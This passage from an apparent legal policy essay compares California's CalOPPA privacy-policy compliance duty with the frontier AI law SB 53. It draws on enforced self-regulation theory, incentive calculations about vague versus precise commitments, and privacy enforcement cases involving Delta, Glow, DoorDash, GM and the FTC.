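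Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states show which reporting duties the First Amendment might forbid. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that made social media companies report to the attorney general on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it reached the same conclusion about a duty to report on the risks that online services posed to children and to plan how to reduce them, because the law made companies give opinions about which content might harm a child.

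A developer could describe SB 53 in similar terms. The act makes it write about catastrophic risk, a subject on which experts disagree, and explain which capabilities it considers dangerous. A company that thinks the whole idea exaggerated still has to publish protocols for managing it. The state's best reply is that the earlier laws concerned companies' judgements about other people's speech, whereas SB 53 concerns the physical dangers of a company's own product and the procedures it follows. A sentence such as "an outside laboratory reviews our tests before every release" is a plain fact about the business. That seems to me the kind of

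 disclosure that courts have usually allowed, and most of the content list asks for sentences like it. The summaries of risk assessments in the transparency reports are more exposed, since they call for the developer's judgement about how dangerous a model is.

In December 2025 xAI sued to block another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. It argued, among other things, that the law compelled speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The ruling only partly supports California's frontier AI statute, because a list of data sources is more obviously factual than an account of catastrophic risk.

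The compliance duty is less likely to be struck down than the posting duty, because it regulates what a developer does rather than what it says. SB 53 is also severable, so if a court strikes down one provision, the others stay in force where they can work without it. A court could strike the duty to publish a framework and leave the duties to write, implement and comply with one. The developer would then have to follow a framework that only its staff could read, unless an attorney general obtained it by subpoena.

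## What theory predicts

Two decades before CalOPPA, the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) that governments should make companies write their own rules and punish them for breaking those rules. He called this one more "impractical" idea for controlling corporate crime, but proposed it because governments would never have enough inspectors to do the job themselves. After interviewing more than 200 senior executives at fifty multinational companies, he concluded that companies could often police themselves better than the state could, but were not necessarily willing to.

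Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, developed the proposal into a full scheme. Enforced self-regulation, as they describe it, works as follows:

1. The state orders each company to write rules suited to its own business.
2. A regulator hears comments from public-interest groups, then approves the rules or sends them back if they are too lax.
3. The company sets up an independent group to inspect its own operations. The group's director must tell the regulator whenever managers overrule the group, and commits a crime by keeping quiet.
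4. The regulator audits the group, and the state can prosecute breaches of the rules.

CalOPPA and SB 53 make companies write rules and penalise breaches, but they omit the regulator's approval and most of the internal policing.

### Why let companies write the rules

A company usually knows its own risks better than the government does. Braithwaite visited an Australian subsidiary of an American drug company where head office sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The government health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. Coglianese and Lazer write in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) that firms know the weak points of their staff and equipment, and can foresee accidents that a visiting inspector would miss. AI developers have a similar advantage because their staff work with a model before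 anyone outside can test it.

Companies can also change their rules faster than a legislature can change a statute. A general rule has to suit every firm in an industry, so regulators can spend years answering objections. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that if researchers discovered a new industrial carcinogen, the state could tell every company to write new precautions immediately. Willing companies would be following theirs while the regulator negotiated with the others. A regulator could also let one company try a new safeguard without having to offer every other company the same exception.

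Rules written for one company can be more precise, too. Many countries require company accounts to be "true and fair", but prosecutors struggle to enforce this standard because a defendant can always find an accountant who thinks its books meet it. If the company had to publish its own accounting methods to investors, a prosecutor would only need to compare the books with those methods. Similarly, a privacy policy or frontier AI framework can give customers, journalists and employees something definite to check, such as "we delete data after 90 days".

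Coglianese and Lazer use the term management-based regulation for laws that require firms to plan how to achieve a public goal. They contrast it with rules that prescribe a particular technology or require a particular result. Management-based regulation suits industries where firms differ widely or change quickly, and where the state cannot easily measure results. They give chemical safety as an example, because no laboratory test shows whether a plant handles chemicals safely and accidents are too rare to serve as a measure.

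Catastrophic AI risk fits that description well. The state can't judge developers by counting catastrophes, and a safeguard written into a statute could soon be out of date. Privacy fits it less well, because a legislature could set a 90-day limit on data storage that made sense for many shops, and an inspector with access to the database could check compliance. The theory therefore gives California a better reason to let AI developers write their own rules than to let websites do so. Even supporters of the approach are cautious. Coglianese and Nash concluded in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that it could produce good results, but probably not ones large or reliable enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

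### The missing conditions

The case for enforced self-regulation depends on the other parts of the scheme. CalOPPA and SB 53 contain few of them.

| Condition | CalOPPA | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator can reject weak rules | No | No |
| The legislature sets minimum standards for the rules | No | No, only a list of subjects |
| Outside groups can comment before the rules take effect | No | No |
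| An independent internal group polices the rules and must report being overruled | No | Partly: the act protects staff who report breaches, but does not make them report |
| Government inspectors check that companies follow the rules | No | No, though developers must report critical safety incidents |
| Outsiders can read the rules | Yes | Yes, except redacted passages |
| The state can penalise a breach | Yes, with proof of fault | Yes |

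The most important omission is review by a regulator. Coglianese and Lazer would let regulators keep plans on file or read them during inspections instead of approving them in advance. But they recommend early involvement when a good plan is hard to specify beforehand, or when firms may treat planning as a paper exercise. Both seem likely with frontier AI. The main argument against early review is its cost, which depends on how many companies the law covers. No agency could read the privacy policy of every website that collects data about Californians, but SB 53 requires a framework only from the few large frontier developers.

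Ayres and Braithwaite found that American mine-safety officials needed only a couple of working days to approve most coal companies' safety plans, and up to 30 for an innovative one. Reviewing an AI framework would probably take longer, and California would have to hire people who could judge it, but a small office could handle a few dozen a year.

The two authors did know of a law under which regulators enforced company plans without approving them first. Under the Clean Water Act, oil companies had to write spill prevention plans and could pay $5,000 a day for departing from them. The Environmental Protection Agency reviewed a plan only if oil spilled, but a professional engineer had to certify that each plan followed good engineering practice. SB 53 does not require anyone independent to certify a framework.

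Coglianese and Lazer model a firm's decisions in two stages. The firm first decides whether to study a risk, weighing the cost of the study against what it expects to gain and the penalty for not planning. Once it has a plan, it learns what the plan would cost to carry out and compares that with the penalty for ignoring it. They think most firms need pressure at both stages. If the regulator can check only whether a firm follows its plan, the firm will probably write the plan that costs it least.

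Enforcing only the plan can even discourage a firm from looking for risks. In one of their examples, a firm sees a 10 per cent chance that a study will reveal an improvement worth $1 million to it, and a 10 per cent chance that it will reveal a safety measure costing $2 million. If the firm may ignore the safety measure, the study has an expected value of $100,000. If the regulator can compel the firm to adopt it, the expected value is minus $100,000, and the firm does not commission the study. A developer that promises to act on whatever its safety tests reveal has a similar reason to test less thoroughly.

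### The cost of a precise promise

Companies might also write rules that let them evade the purpose of the law. Ayres and Braithwaite admitted they had no satisfactory answer, except that companies find ways around every kind of regulation. They suspected that simple rules written for one company would be no easier to evade than complicated general ones, but said only evidence could settle the question.

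A small calculation shows why the problem is worse when nobody reviews the rules. Suppose an AI developer is deciding how to word its commitment to outside review. It could write "an outside laboratory reviews our biological-weapons tests before every release", or "we involve outside experts where appropriate". For either sentence, the penalty it should expect is:

expected penalty = number of occasions × chance of breach × chance of detection × fine

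The developer plans 20 releases. It intends to keep the precise promise, but deadlines and mix-ups create a 5 per cent chance of breaking it each time. The attorney general has a 10 per cent chance of discovering and proving a breach, and the fine is $1 million. These figures are only illustrative, but they give:

20 × 0.05 × 0.10 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

The vague promise is much harder to break. If the chance is one in 10,000 per release, the expected penalty falls to $200.

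If the developer treats the laboratory the same way under both sentences, the vague wording doesn't improve safety but saves the developer $99,800 in expected fines. Even a conscientious company therefore has a reason to promise less than it actually does. If careful and careless companies both follow this reasoning, they publish similar sentences, and readers can no longer tell from them which companies are careful.

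The developer also has little financial reason to improve under the precise promise. Halving the chance of a breach would save $50,000 in expected fines over 20 releases, so the developer would spend at most $2,500 per release on better checks if fines were its only concern. Braithwaite recounted an earlier argument by the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser that when the state tightens a standard, some firms find it cheaper to break the rule and risk the penalty. A company that writes its own standard can instead write a looser one, which costs less than risking the penalty.

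### What would make companies promise more

A substantive minimum removes a company's incentive to write a vague policy. If the law required an outside review before every release, the developer would face the expected penalty of $100,000 whichever sentence it published. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted fixed limits for some dangers for much the same reason. They thought the maximum level of dust in coal mines should be national and non-negotiable, and that any mine unable to meet it should close.

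A legislature could instead require precision, as New York does by asking for detail. If the attorney general had a 50 per cent chance of winning a $1 million penalty over the vague sentence itself, the developer would save money by writing the precise one. But it could also write "one of our engineers spends an hour reviewing the test results", which is precise and easy to keep. A rule about precision makes promises easier to enforce without making them stricter. Coglianese and Lazer also warn that very detailed requirements take away the flexibility that justified letting firms write the plan.

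Customers and investors can also change the calculation. Suppose a hospital group will sign a contract worth $5 million in profit only with a developer that promises outside reviews. The developer has a good reason to make the promise, since $5 million far exceeds the expected fines and probably the laboratory's fees too. But a developer that does not intend to keep the promise also has a good reason to make it. If it skips all 20 reviews, its expected fines are $2 million, which leaves it $3 million ahead. The expected fines would exceed the profit only if the chance of detection were above 25 per cent. Commercial rewards therefore work much better if the hospital group can check the reviews itself or would cancel the contract after a breach.

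Limits on a company's freedom to weaken its published policy have mixed effects. SB 53 lets a developer delete a promise as long as it publishes and justifies the change. If the developer foresees half of its likely breaches and deletes the promise before they happen, its expected fines fall from $100,000 to $50,000. It can then promise more, but others can rely on the promise less. A rule that froze each commitment for a year would make the promise more reliable, but would also make a cautious developer less willing to write it. Such a limit works best when the law also sets a minimum standard for the substance of the commitments, or when customers pay for firm commitments.

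### The fine and the company's revenue

For a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold, the maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, or about seventeen and a half hours of sales. The percentage falls as the company grows:

| Annual revenue | $1 million as a share | Equivalent in sales |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | 17.5 hours |
| $5 billion | 0.02% | 1 hour 45 minutes |
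| $50 billion | 0.002% | 10.5 minutes |

Twenty separate violations could cost up to $20 million, or 4 per cent of revenue for a company at the threshold, though a minor lapse would probably cost much less than the maximum.

Earlier proposals had higher penalties. The maximum in SB 53 was $10 million until late amendments reduced it, according to California State Assembly committee staff. The vetoed SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10 per cent of the cost of computing power for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If that cost was $200 million, the caps would have been $20 million and $60 million.

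But a larger fine would not solve the problem of vague promises. At $10 million per violation, the precise promise in the example would carry an expected penalty of $1 million, while the vague one would still carry only $2,000. The developer would have more reason to keep a precise promise once it had made one, but also more reason to avoid making it. Higher fines help most when the company can't avoid them by rewording its promises.

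This calculation omits some things that companies care about. Ayres and Braithwaite found large corporations almost obsessively anxious to avoid public embarrassment, which can harm them more than a fine. They also rejected the idea that a company acts as a single calculating person. In the drug, coal and nursing-home industries, Braithwaite had seen internal safety groups win arguments against executives who wanted to put profit first. A developer's safety team might want a precise commitment to strengthen its position in such an argument. If motives like these are strong enough, companies will write stricter policies than fines alone would lead them to write.

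### Four predictions

The theory and the incentives lead to four predictions about laws that enforce a company's own policy without reviewing it:

1. **Policies will become nearly universal.** Publishing a policy is cheap, and anyone can see whether a company has done it. This is a weaker test for AI than for privacy, because the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, according to the findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

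2. **Policies will grow longer or vaguer.** New subjects on a content list add text, and lawyers have a reason to qualify each promise. Ayres and Braithwaite expected company-written rules to be simple and specific, but they also expected a regulator to reject weak ones. If policies became more precise without such review, the incentive model would be missing something important.

3. **Outsiders will seldom detect breaches.** A customer cannot see whether a shop deleted her records, and a reader of a framework cannot see whether a laboratory finished its review. Most evidence should come from employees, leaks and official investigations. Promises about visible conduct, such as which trackers a website loads, should be an exception.

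4. **Enforcers will prefer general deception law.** It covers more kinds of misconduct and spares them CalOPPA's fault standard. The prediction is weaker for SB 53, which has no such standard for breaches of a framework. Frequent cases that relied on the compliance duty alone would count against it.

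## The enforcement record in privacy

CalOPPA has been in force since 2004, but lawyers who write about its enforcement mention only three public cases: a suit against Delta Air Lines in 2012, a settlement with the fertility app Glow in 2020, and a settlement with the delivery company DoorDash in 2024. The California attorney general brought all three. The privacy-software company DataGrail named the same cases in *DoorDash Reaches CCPA and CalOPPA Settlement With California Attorney General* and called enforcement of the act rare.

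No complete count of CalOPPA actions appears to exist, and one would be hard to make. Prosecutors enforce the act through the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), so a search of complaints' front pages may miss cases that involve CalOPPA. The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2020) in the Glow case cites a medical privacy law, the UCL and the state's false advertising law. But the attorney general also alleged a breach of CalOPPA, according to Wyrick Robbins' *The California Attorney General's Settlement with Glow*, a law firm's account of the case. District attorneys can bring similar claims in their own county courts, which makes a full search harder still.

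A prosecutor can accuse a company of posting no policy, posting a policy that omits required content, or breaking the policy it posted. Only the last charge depends on the duty to follow a posted policy.

| | No policy posted | Deficient policy | Breach of own policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta (2012) | Charged | | Charged | Dismissed in 2013, affirmed in 2016 |
| Glow (2020) | | | Charged | $250,000 settlement, which also covered other laws |
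| DoorDash (2024) | | Charged | | $375,000 settlement, which also covered another law |

Two of the known cases therefore involve the compliance duty. One was decided on a point of airline law and the other settled, so neither led to a ruling on what the duty requires.

### App stores and warning letters

Kamala Harris, then attorney general, began by enlisting the app stores. In February 2012 she announced an agreement with Amazon, Apple, Google, Hewlett-Packard, Microsoft and BlackBerry maker Research In Motion. The companies agreed to give app developers a place to submit a privacy policy or a link to one, so that users could read it before downloading the app. They also agreed to let users report apps that broke the law. Facebook joined in June. The agreement let the state reach thousands of developers through seven companies, without creating any new legal duties.

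Harris's office then began writing to up to 100 developers in late October 2012, according to Fenwick's *Privacy Litigation Alert*. Each had 30 days either to explain how and when it would comply or to argue that the act did not cover its app. SC Magazine's *California sues Delta Air Lines over mobile privacy* reported that the recipients included United Airlines and the restaurant-booking service OpenTable. Harris's spokesman told the magazine that the letters were going out on a rolling basis, but would not say whether more suits would follow.

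The act leaves open what counts as one violation. In the letter to Delta dated 26 October, which is attached to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2012), a deputy attorney general wrote that the maximum penalty of $2,500 applied to "each copy of the unlawful app" that Californians downloaded. On that reading, 100,000 downloads could cost a company $250 million. No court in the case ruled on this reading.

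Delta is the only recipient known to have faced a suit. The others may have posted policies, persuaded the state that the act did not apply to them, or ignored the letter without consequence. The state does not appear to have published their replies.

### The suit against Delta

California Attorney General Harris sued Delta on 6 December 2012. The Associated Press' *Calif. sues Delta Airlines over mobile app privacy* described the suit as the first legal test of the act. Delta's app let passengers check in, rebook flights and pay for baggage. It also used the phone's location to find the nearest airport lounge and could store a photograph of the passenger's parking space. Harris alleged that customers had downloaded the app millions of times since 2010 and that Delta had never posted a privacy policy for it.

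Delta did have a policy on its website, but that policy did not mention the app, location data or photographs. On this basis, the state added a second charge alleging that the app did not comply with the website policy, though it did not identify a sentence that Delta had broken. The technology lawyer Howard, in *Delta Sued for Failure to Include In-App Privacy Policy*, called the charge "somewhat puzzling", since the main complaint was that the app had no policy at all. He supposed that the state would rely on the types of data that the app collected but the website policy left out.

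On that theory, a company that lists the data it collects also promises to collect nothing else. A court might accept this if the company presented the list as complete. Otherwise, the omission looks more like a defect in the policy than a violation of it.

The 30-day grace period for posting a policy may explain why the state wanted the extra charge, though this is a guess about its motives. Delta's grace period ended on 25 November, 11 days before the suit, so most of the downloads since 2010 probably could not count against it. The state pointed out in its complaint that the compliance duty has no grace period, so a charge under that duty might have covered the earlier downloads.

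The trial court dismissed the case in May 2013 without deciding whether Delta had broken the act. Judge Marla Miller accepted Delta's argument that the federal Airline Deregulation Act pre-empted the claim, according to Crowell & Moring's *California Court Dismisses Complaint Alleging Airline Privacy Violations*. That statute stops states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services.

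The state appealed and lost again in *The People ex rel. Kamala Harris v. Delta Air Lines, Inc.* (California Court of Appeal, 2016). The attorney general had argued that CalOPPA demanded too little to count as regulation of an airline. She relied on a legislative committee's description of the 2003 bill, which said that "any policy will do" as long as a company has one and follows it.

The judges disagreed. They reasoned that the app gave customers access to Delta's services, and that CalOPPA controlled how Delta ran the app by requiring the airline to post a description of its data collection where users could find it. If every state had its own version of the act, Delta might need a different app for each. The attorney general replied that compliance cost little, because Delta had posted a policy within a day of the suit. The judges held that the federal statute displaces state laws on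 airline services regardless of what they cost to follow.

The decision exempts airlines, but not other businesses, from state enforcement of CalOPPA over apps like Delta's. Airlines remain subject to a federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices. The Court of Appeal noted that the Department of Transportation treats an airline's failure to follow its own privacy policy as a violation of that ban.

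The ruling is also a warning for states with similar laws in other fields. California argued that a company could write whatever policy it liked, but the judges still called the act "prescriptive". If Congress passed an equally broad pre-emption clause for AI, a state probably could not save its law by arguing that developers write their own frameworks.

### Glow and DoorDash

The Glow case comes closest to the situation the compliance duty was meant for. Users gave the app details about their menstrual cycles, sexual activity and pregnancies. Glow had told them that it took security measures to protect the information under its control, but in 2016 Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, found that a stranger who knew a user's email address could link an account to hers and see some of this information. According to Wyrick Robbins, the attorney general alleged that Glow broke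 CalOPPA by failing to comply with its posted policies, and that it misled consumers and neglected basic security.

California filed its complaint against Glow together with a settlement on 17 September 2020, and the court approved the settlement the next day, according to Byte Back's *Settlement Agreement with Health App Developer Part of Emerging Trend* (2020). Glow agreed to pay $250,000 and to build privacy and security into the design of its new features, but did not admit liability. WilmerHale's *California Settles with Glow App Over Alleged Privacy and Security Violations* (2020) described the terms governing Glow's future conduct as highly prescriptive and lasting two to three years.

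No one can tell how much of the $250,000 was for the broken promise. The medical privacy law protected users whatever Glow had told them, and the false advertising law covered its misleading statements, so the state could probably have won a similar settlement without CalOPPA. But the case shows that prosecutors will use the compliance duty to enforce general promises about security as well as precise ones such as "we delete data after 90 days".

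DoorDash allegedly breached CalOPPA by failing to disclose in its privacy policy that it gave personal information to marketing cooperatives, whose members exchange customer data so that they can advertise to each other's customers. CalOPPA requires a policy to identify the categories of outside parties that may receive such information. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces Settlement with DoorDash* (2024) describes a single transfer in January 2020, in which DoorDash gave Californians' names, addresses and transaction histories to a cooperative it belonged to.

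The state also charged DoorDash under the California Consumer Privacy Act, or CCPA, which took effect that month. The CCPA gives people the right to stop a business from selling their data. The attorney general treated the transfer as a sale even though DoorDash received advertising opportunities instead of cash. DoorDash had neither told customers about the sale nor let them opt out.

DoorDash agreed to pay $375,000, comply with the CCPA and CalOPPA, review its contracts with marketing and analytics suppliers, and report to the attorney general every year on any possible sales of data. CalOPPA alone would have let DoorDash fix the problem by adding a sentence about marketing cooperatives to its policy, but the CCPA also required it to offer customers a way to refuse the sale of their data.

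### The newer law takes over

Regulators now bring privacy cases much more often, but mostly under the CCPA. Coblentz Patch Duffy & Bass's *2026 Spring Privacy Report* (2026) lists 12 California actions between March 2025 and May 2026, with payments totaling about $22.9 million. The attorney general brought five, and the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, brought seven. Most were against businesses that made it hard to opt out of data sales or did not act on the requests they received. The two known CalOPPA settlements total $625,000 over the life of the act, and both also covered breaches of other laws.

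In the largest of the 12 cases, General Motors broke a promise in its privacy policy. GM used OnStar, its navigation and emergency service, to collect data on where and how people drove. According to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026), GM sold the data of hundreds of thousands of Californians to two data brokers between 2020 and 2024. The brokers wanted the data for a driver-rating product for insurers. GM had stated in its privacy policy that it did not sell driving or location data, and that it would disclose such data for insurance purposes only at the customer's express direction.

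If these allegations are true, GM breached its own policy materially and over several years. It also had an internal programme that required it to tell customers which parties might receive their data, so the state would have had good evidence that GM acted knowingly or at least negligently. Yet the attorney general's announcement names the CCPA and the UCL as the laws GM broke, and does not mention CalOPPA. Loeb & Loeb's *Unpacking California's Record CCPA Settlement with GM Over Connected Vehicle Data Sales* (2026) adds the False Advertising Law.

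The CCPA restricts how long a business can keep data and what it can use the data for, so GM could have violated it even with an accurate privacy policy. The state accused GM of keeping driving data long after OnStar needed it and then selling it. CalOPPA would have covered that only if GM had promised to delete the data.

GM agreed to pay $12.75 million, delete most of the driving data it still held, and stop selling such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years, subject to the court's approval. It had reportedly earned about $20 million from the sales nationwide. If California accounted for about 12 per cent of that, in line with its share of the American population, GM earned about $2.4 million there and agreed to pay about five times as much. A company that weighed only these earnings against this penalty would still expect to profit from the sales if it thought its chance of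 being caught was below about 19 per cent.

No public action from 2025 or 2026 clearly relies on CalOPPA. The front page of the California Attorney General's 2025 complaint against the streaming service Sling TV cites only the CCPA and the UCL. The front page of the Attorney General's May 2026 complaint against the former 23andMe, a genetic-testing company, cites a genetic privacy law, the CCPA, the UCL and the false advertising law. Either complaint could still contain a CalOPPA charge further in, as the Glow complaint shows.

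These cases partly support the prediction that enforcers would prefer general deception law to the compliance duty. Prosecutors added deception claims against Glow and GM, but they relied most on a newer statute that sets substantive rules, which the prediction did not cover.

### Private suits

A private plaintiff can cite a breach of CalOPPA as the "unlawful" practice in a UCL claim, but must have lost money or property because of the breach. When Harris sued Delta, the lawyers Nadel and Romero (2012) predicted in *"Fly Delta" May Get Grounded by California Attorney General* that users of free apps would struggle to meet this requirement.

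The plaintiffs in *In re Facebook Privacy Litigation* alleged that Facebook had violated its privacy policy by passing users' identities to advertisers when they clicked on ads. A federal judge dismissed their UCL claim in 2011 because they had paid nothing for the service and so had lost no money or property. A federal appeals court upheld that dismissal in 2014 but revived their contract claim, because they had alleged that the disclosure reduced the sales value of their information.

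Some judges have since been more generous to plaintiffs. In *Calhoun v. Google* (2021), people who used the Chrome browser without synchronising it to a Google account alleged that Google collected their data despite a promise in Chrome's privacy notice. The judge accepted the loss of personal information as an economic injury and let their UCL claim proceed. Paying customers can also argue that they would have paid less for a service if they had known the company would ignore its policy.

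The GM case shows why a serious breach may still leave customers with little to claim. Some insurers in other states raised drivers' premiums based on such data, but California bars insurers from using driving data to set rates. The California Attorney General concluded that the sales had not raised Californians' premiums. A California driver who sued under the UCL would have to show some other loss, perhaps part of the OnStar subscription fee.

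Some airline passengers sued JetBlue, American and Northwest under the consumer laws of Texas, New York, Minnesota, Tennessee and many other states for sharing their booking records contrary to the airlines' privacy policies. Federal judges ruled in 2004 and 2005 that the Airline Deregulation Act pre-empted all of these claims. The Court of Appeal recounted those rulings when it reached the same conclusion about CalOPPA.

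Nobody appears to have counted how often private plaintiffs have cited CalOPPA, and no well-known judgment has awarded any of them money for a breach of the act's compliance duty. Voters restricted private UCL claims soon after the act took effect, so the insurers' prediction of a wave of lawsuits was never fairly tested.

### Broken promises before the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought deception claims over broken privacy promises since 1998, without a general federal compliance duty to rely on.

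The FTC brought its first internet privacy case against GeoCities, which hosted free personal websites. People who joined could choose to give details such as their income, education and marital status. The FTC alleged that GeoCities told them it would not release these details without permission, then disclosed them to outside marketers. The company settled in 1998 without admitting the charges or paying a fine. The settlement required it to post a clear notice of what information it collected, why, and who would receive it, five years before California imposed a similar duty on commercial websites.

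The FTC's case against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme, concerned whether a new privacy policy governs data collected under the old one, a question CalOPPA leaves open. Gateway had promised in its policy not to sell, rent or lend customers' information without their consent. In 2003 it began renting out the information anyway. A couple of months later it rewrote the policy to allow this and applied the new version to data it had already collected.

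In 2004 the FTC charged that Gateway had deceived customers by renting out their data while the old promise was still posted, and by failing to tell them about the change as it had said it would. It also charged that applying the new policy to data Gateway had already collected was unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh, so the FTC can prove unfairness without showing that anyone was misled. Gateway agreed to give up the $4,608 it had earned from renting the data and to get customers' consent before applying later policy changes to data it already held.

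CalOPPA's compliance duty would have covered the first weeks of Gateway's conduct, when it was breaking its posted policy. The FTC also held Gateway to the old promise after the company rewrote the policy, which California's statute does not clearly require. The FTC's theory works well for personal data because customers handed over specific information under a specific promise. It would be harder to apply to an AI developer that weakens its safety framework before releasing a new model, since the people at risk may never have given the developer anything or read the framework.

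The FTC's action against Facebook shows how the agency's penalties work. In 2011 the FTC alleged, among other things, that Facebook had made public information that users had marked as private, and had shared data with advertisers after promising not to. The final order, issued in 2012, imposed no fine. It barred Facebook from further misrepresentations and required it to get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings and to obtain an independent privacy assessment every two years for 20 years.

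In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the order, partly by letting apps collect data about users' friends while telling those friends they could control who saw their information. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it did too little to change Facebook's incentives.

The FTC could seek that penalty because Facebook was already under an order. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice, but it can seek tens of thousands of dollars for each violation of an order. An order therefore works like a compliance duty for a single company, with much larger penalties than CalOPPA's. But the duty usually begins only after the company has broken one set of promises, whereas CalOPPA and SB 53 allow penalties for the first breach.

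The outside assessments did not prevent the second breach. The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy programme for the two years to February 2017 and concluded that its controls were working effectively. During part of that period, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica held data that an app had collected on tens of millions of Facebook users. Critics, including the former FTC lawyer Megan Gray, objected that the assessments relied too heavily on companies' own descriptions of their controls. Illinois will require AI developers to hire auditors, who could make the same mistake, although the state gives them broad access to the developers' records.

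GM's sales of driving data led to a federal case as well as the Californian one. The FTC alleged that GM had used a misleading enrolment process and sold drivers' data without their informed consent. CyberInsider's *California hits GM with record $12.75M fine for selling driver location data* noted that the FTC finalised an order in January 2026. The order bars GM from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years but carries no fine, whereas California obtained a similar ban and $12.75 million.

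### A common law of privacy?

The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog gave the best-known account of these federal cases in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014). They counted about 170 privacy complaints since 1997, including some under specific federal privacy statutes. Almost all ended in settlements, so the courts had decided very little. Solove and Hartzog argued that the settlements still worked like common law, the rules judges build case by case. The FTC tried to be consistent, and lawyers studied each new settlement to learn what their clients should avoid.

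They also argued that the FTC had moved well beyond enforcing the literal words of privacy policies. In 2009, it alleged that the retailer Sears had deceived customers, even though Sears had disclosed the full extent of its tracking software deep in a long licence agreement, because customers who read the more prominent description would not have expected so much tracking. The FTC also clarified what vague promises of "reasonable" security required by identifying specific failures, such as storing sensitive data without encryption, in case after case.

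This matters for the theory that companies will protect themselves by writing vaguely. If a regulator keeps bringing cases over a vague phrase, the phrase gradually acquires a meaning, and a company may end up bound to more than it intended. The FTC brought roughly ten privacy complaints a year over the period Solove and Hartzog studied, while California brought one known CalOPPA case in the same years. No comparable body of decisions has formed around CalOPPA's compliance duty.

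The legal scholar Justin Hurwitz disputed the comparison with common law in *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law* (2016). Judges make common law after hearing both sides and must explain their decisions, whereas the FTC chooses its cases and writes the complaints. A company may settle even a weak case because a trial would cost more, so its settlement shows what the FTC wanted but not necessarily what the law requires.

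Courts have given some support to both sides. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), an appeals court let the FTC pursue a hotel company for poor data security, and held that the company had fair notice that the law could apply to it. But the judges thought earlier consent orders gave little guidance on what the law specifically required. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order that told a medical laboratory to maintain a reasonable security programme, because the order was too vague to enforce.

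Hurwitz's objection is stronger against treating FTC settlements as law than against the claim that they influence companies. Lawyers can reasonably advise a client to avoid whatever the FTC last complained about, even if they think the FTC would have lost in court.

### Warnings, deterrence and undetected breaches

A law may have had a substantial effect even if it has produced few cases, because some companies comply to avoid being sued. *Calif. AG's Delta Privacy Suit Puts Other Cos. On Notice* (Grande, 2012) cites lawyers who said the Delta suit sent companies scrambling to re-examine what they disclosed in their apps. Lawyers who sell privacy advice have a reason to emphasise such alarm, but Delta's own behaviour supports their account. The company had gone more than two years without a policy for its app, and posted one within a day of being sued. This is good evidence that a suit can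 make a company post a policy, but not that companies became more careful about keeping the promises they had already made.

Regulators also settle matters privately. The attorney general's office began sending companies notices of alleged CCPA violations the day it could first enforce the law, in July 2020. According to Wyrick Robbins' *Worth the Wait?*, the notices were confidential, and outsiders saw very little activity until the attorney general published 27 case summaries. The office explained that it does not generally release information about its investigations, in a statement reproduced in Reflectiz's *CCPA Enforcement Case Examples*. It may have sent CalOPPA warnings confidentially too. The 2012 letters became publicly known because Harris chose to announce her campaign.

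Other breaches never come to a regulator's attention. GM sold driving data for about four years before the New York Times reported in 2024 that carmakers were sharing it with insurers. CalPrivacy had begun investigating connected vehicles in 2023, but state prosecutors joined only after the report. Outside testers found Glow's security flaws. In both cases, ordinary customers had little chance of finding the problem by comparing the company's policy with what they could see on their screens.

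The number of cases is therefore weak evidence of the number of breaches. The two known charges under the compliance duty in 22 years could have resulted from 20 breaches, if one in ten led to a public case, or from 20,000, if one in 10,000 did.

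## Studies of privacy policy texts

Breaches of privacy policies are mostly hidden, but the policies are public, and researchers have collected more than a million of them. The texts show how many websites posted a policy, how hard the policies are to read, and how precise their promises are. Of these, precision matters most for a company's legal duty to follow its policy, whereas reading difficulty mainly affects customers.

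### Most busy sites had policies before the act

In March 1998, FTC staff visited 1,402 commercial websites and published the results in *Privacy Online*. In their general sample of 674 sites, 92 per cent collected personal information, but only 14 per cent disclosed anything about what they did with it. Staff counted even a sentence such as "Click here to be on our mailing list" as a disclosure. Of the sites that collected data, 2 per cent had a full privacy policy.

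Mary Culnan of Georgetown University ran similar surveys in 1999, and the FTC repeated its own in early 2000. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000), which reuses the title of an earlier report, gives the results of all three rounds. The 1998 figures for full policies exclude the small share of sites that collected no personal information.

| | Busiest sites: any disclosure | Busiest sites: full policy | Random sample: any disclosure | Random sample: full policy |
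|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 71% | 44% | 14% | 2% |
| 1999 | 93% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 2000 | 100% | 97% | 88% | 62% |

The random samples exaggerate the rise. In 1998 the FTC drew its sample from all American commercial sites likely to interest consumers, but in 2000 only from those with at least 39,000 visitors a month. Busier sites were more likely to post a policy. The columns for the busiest sites give a fairer comparison.

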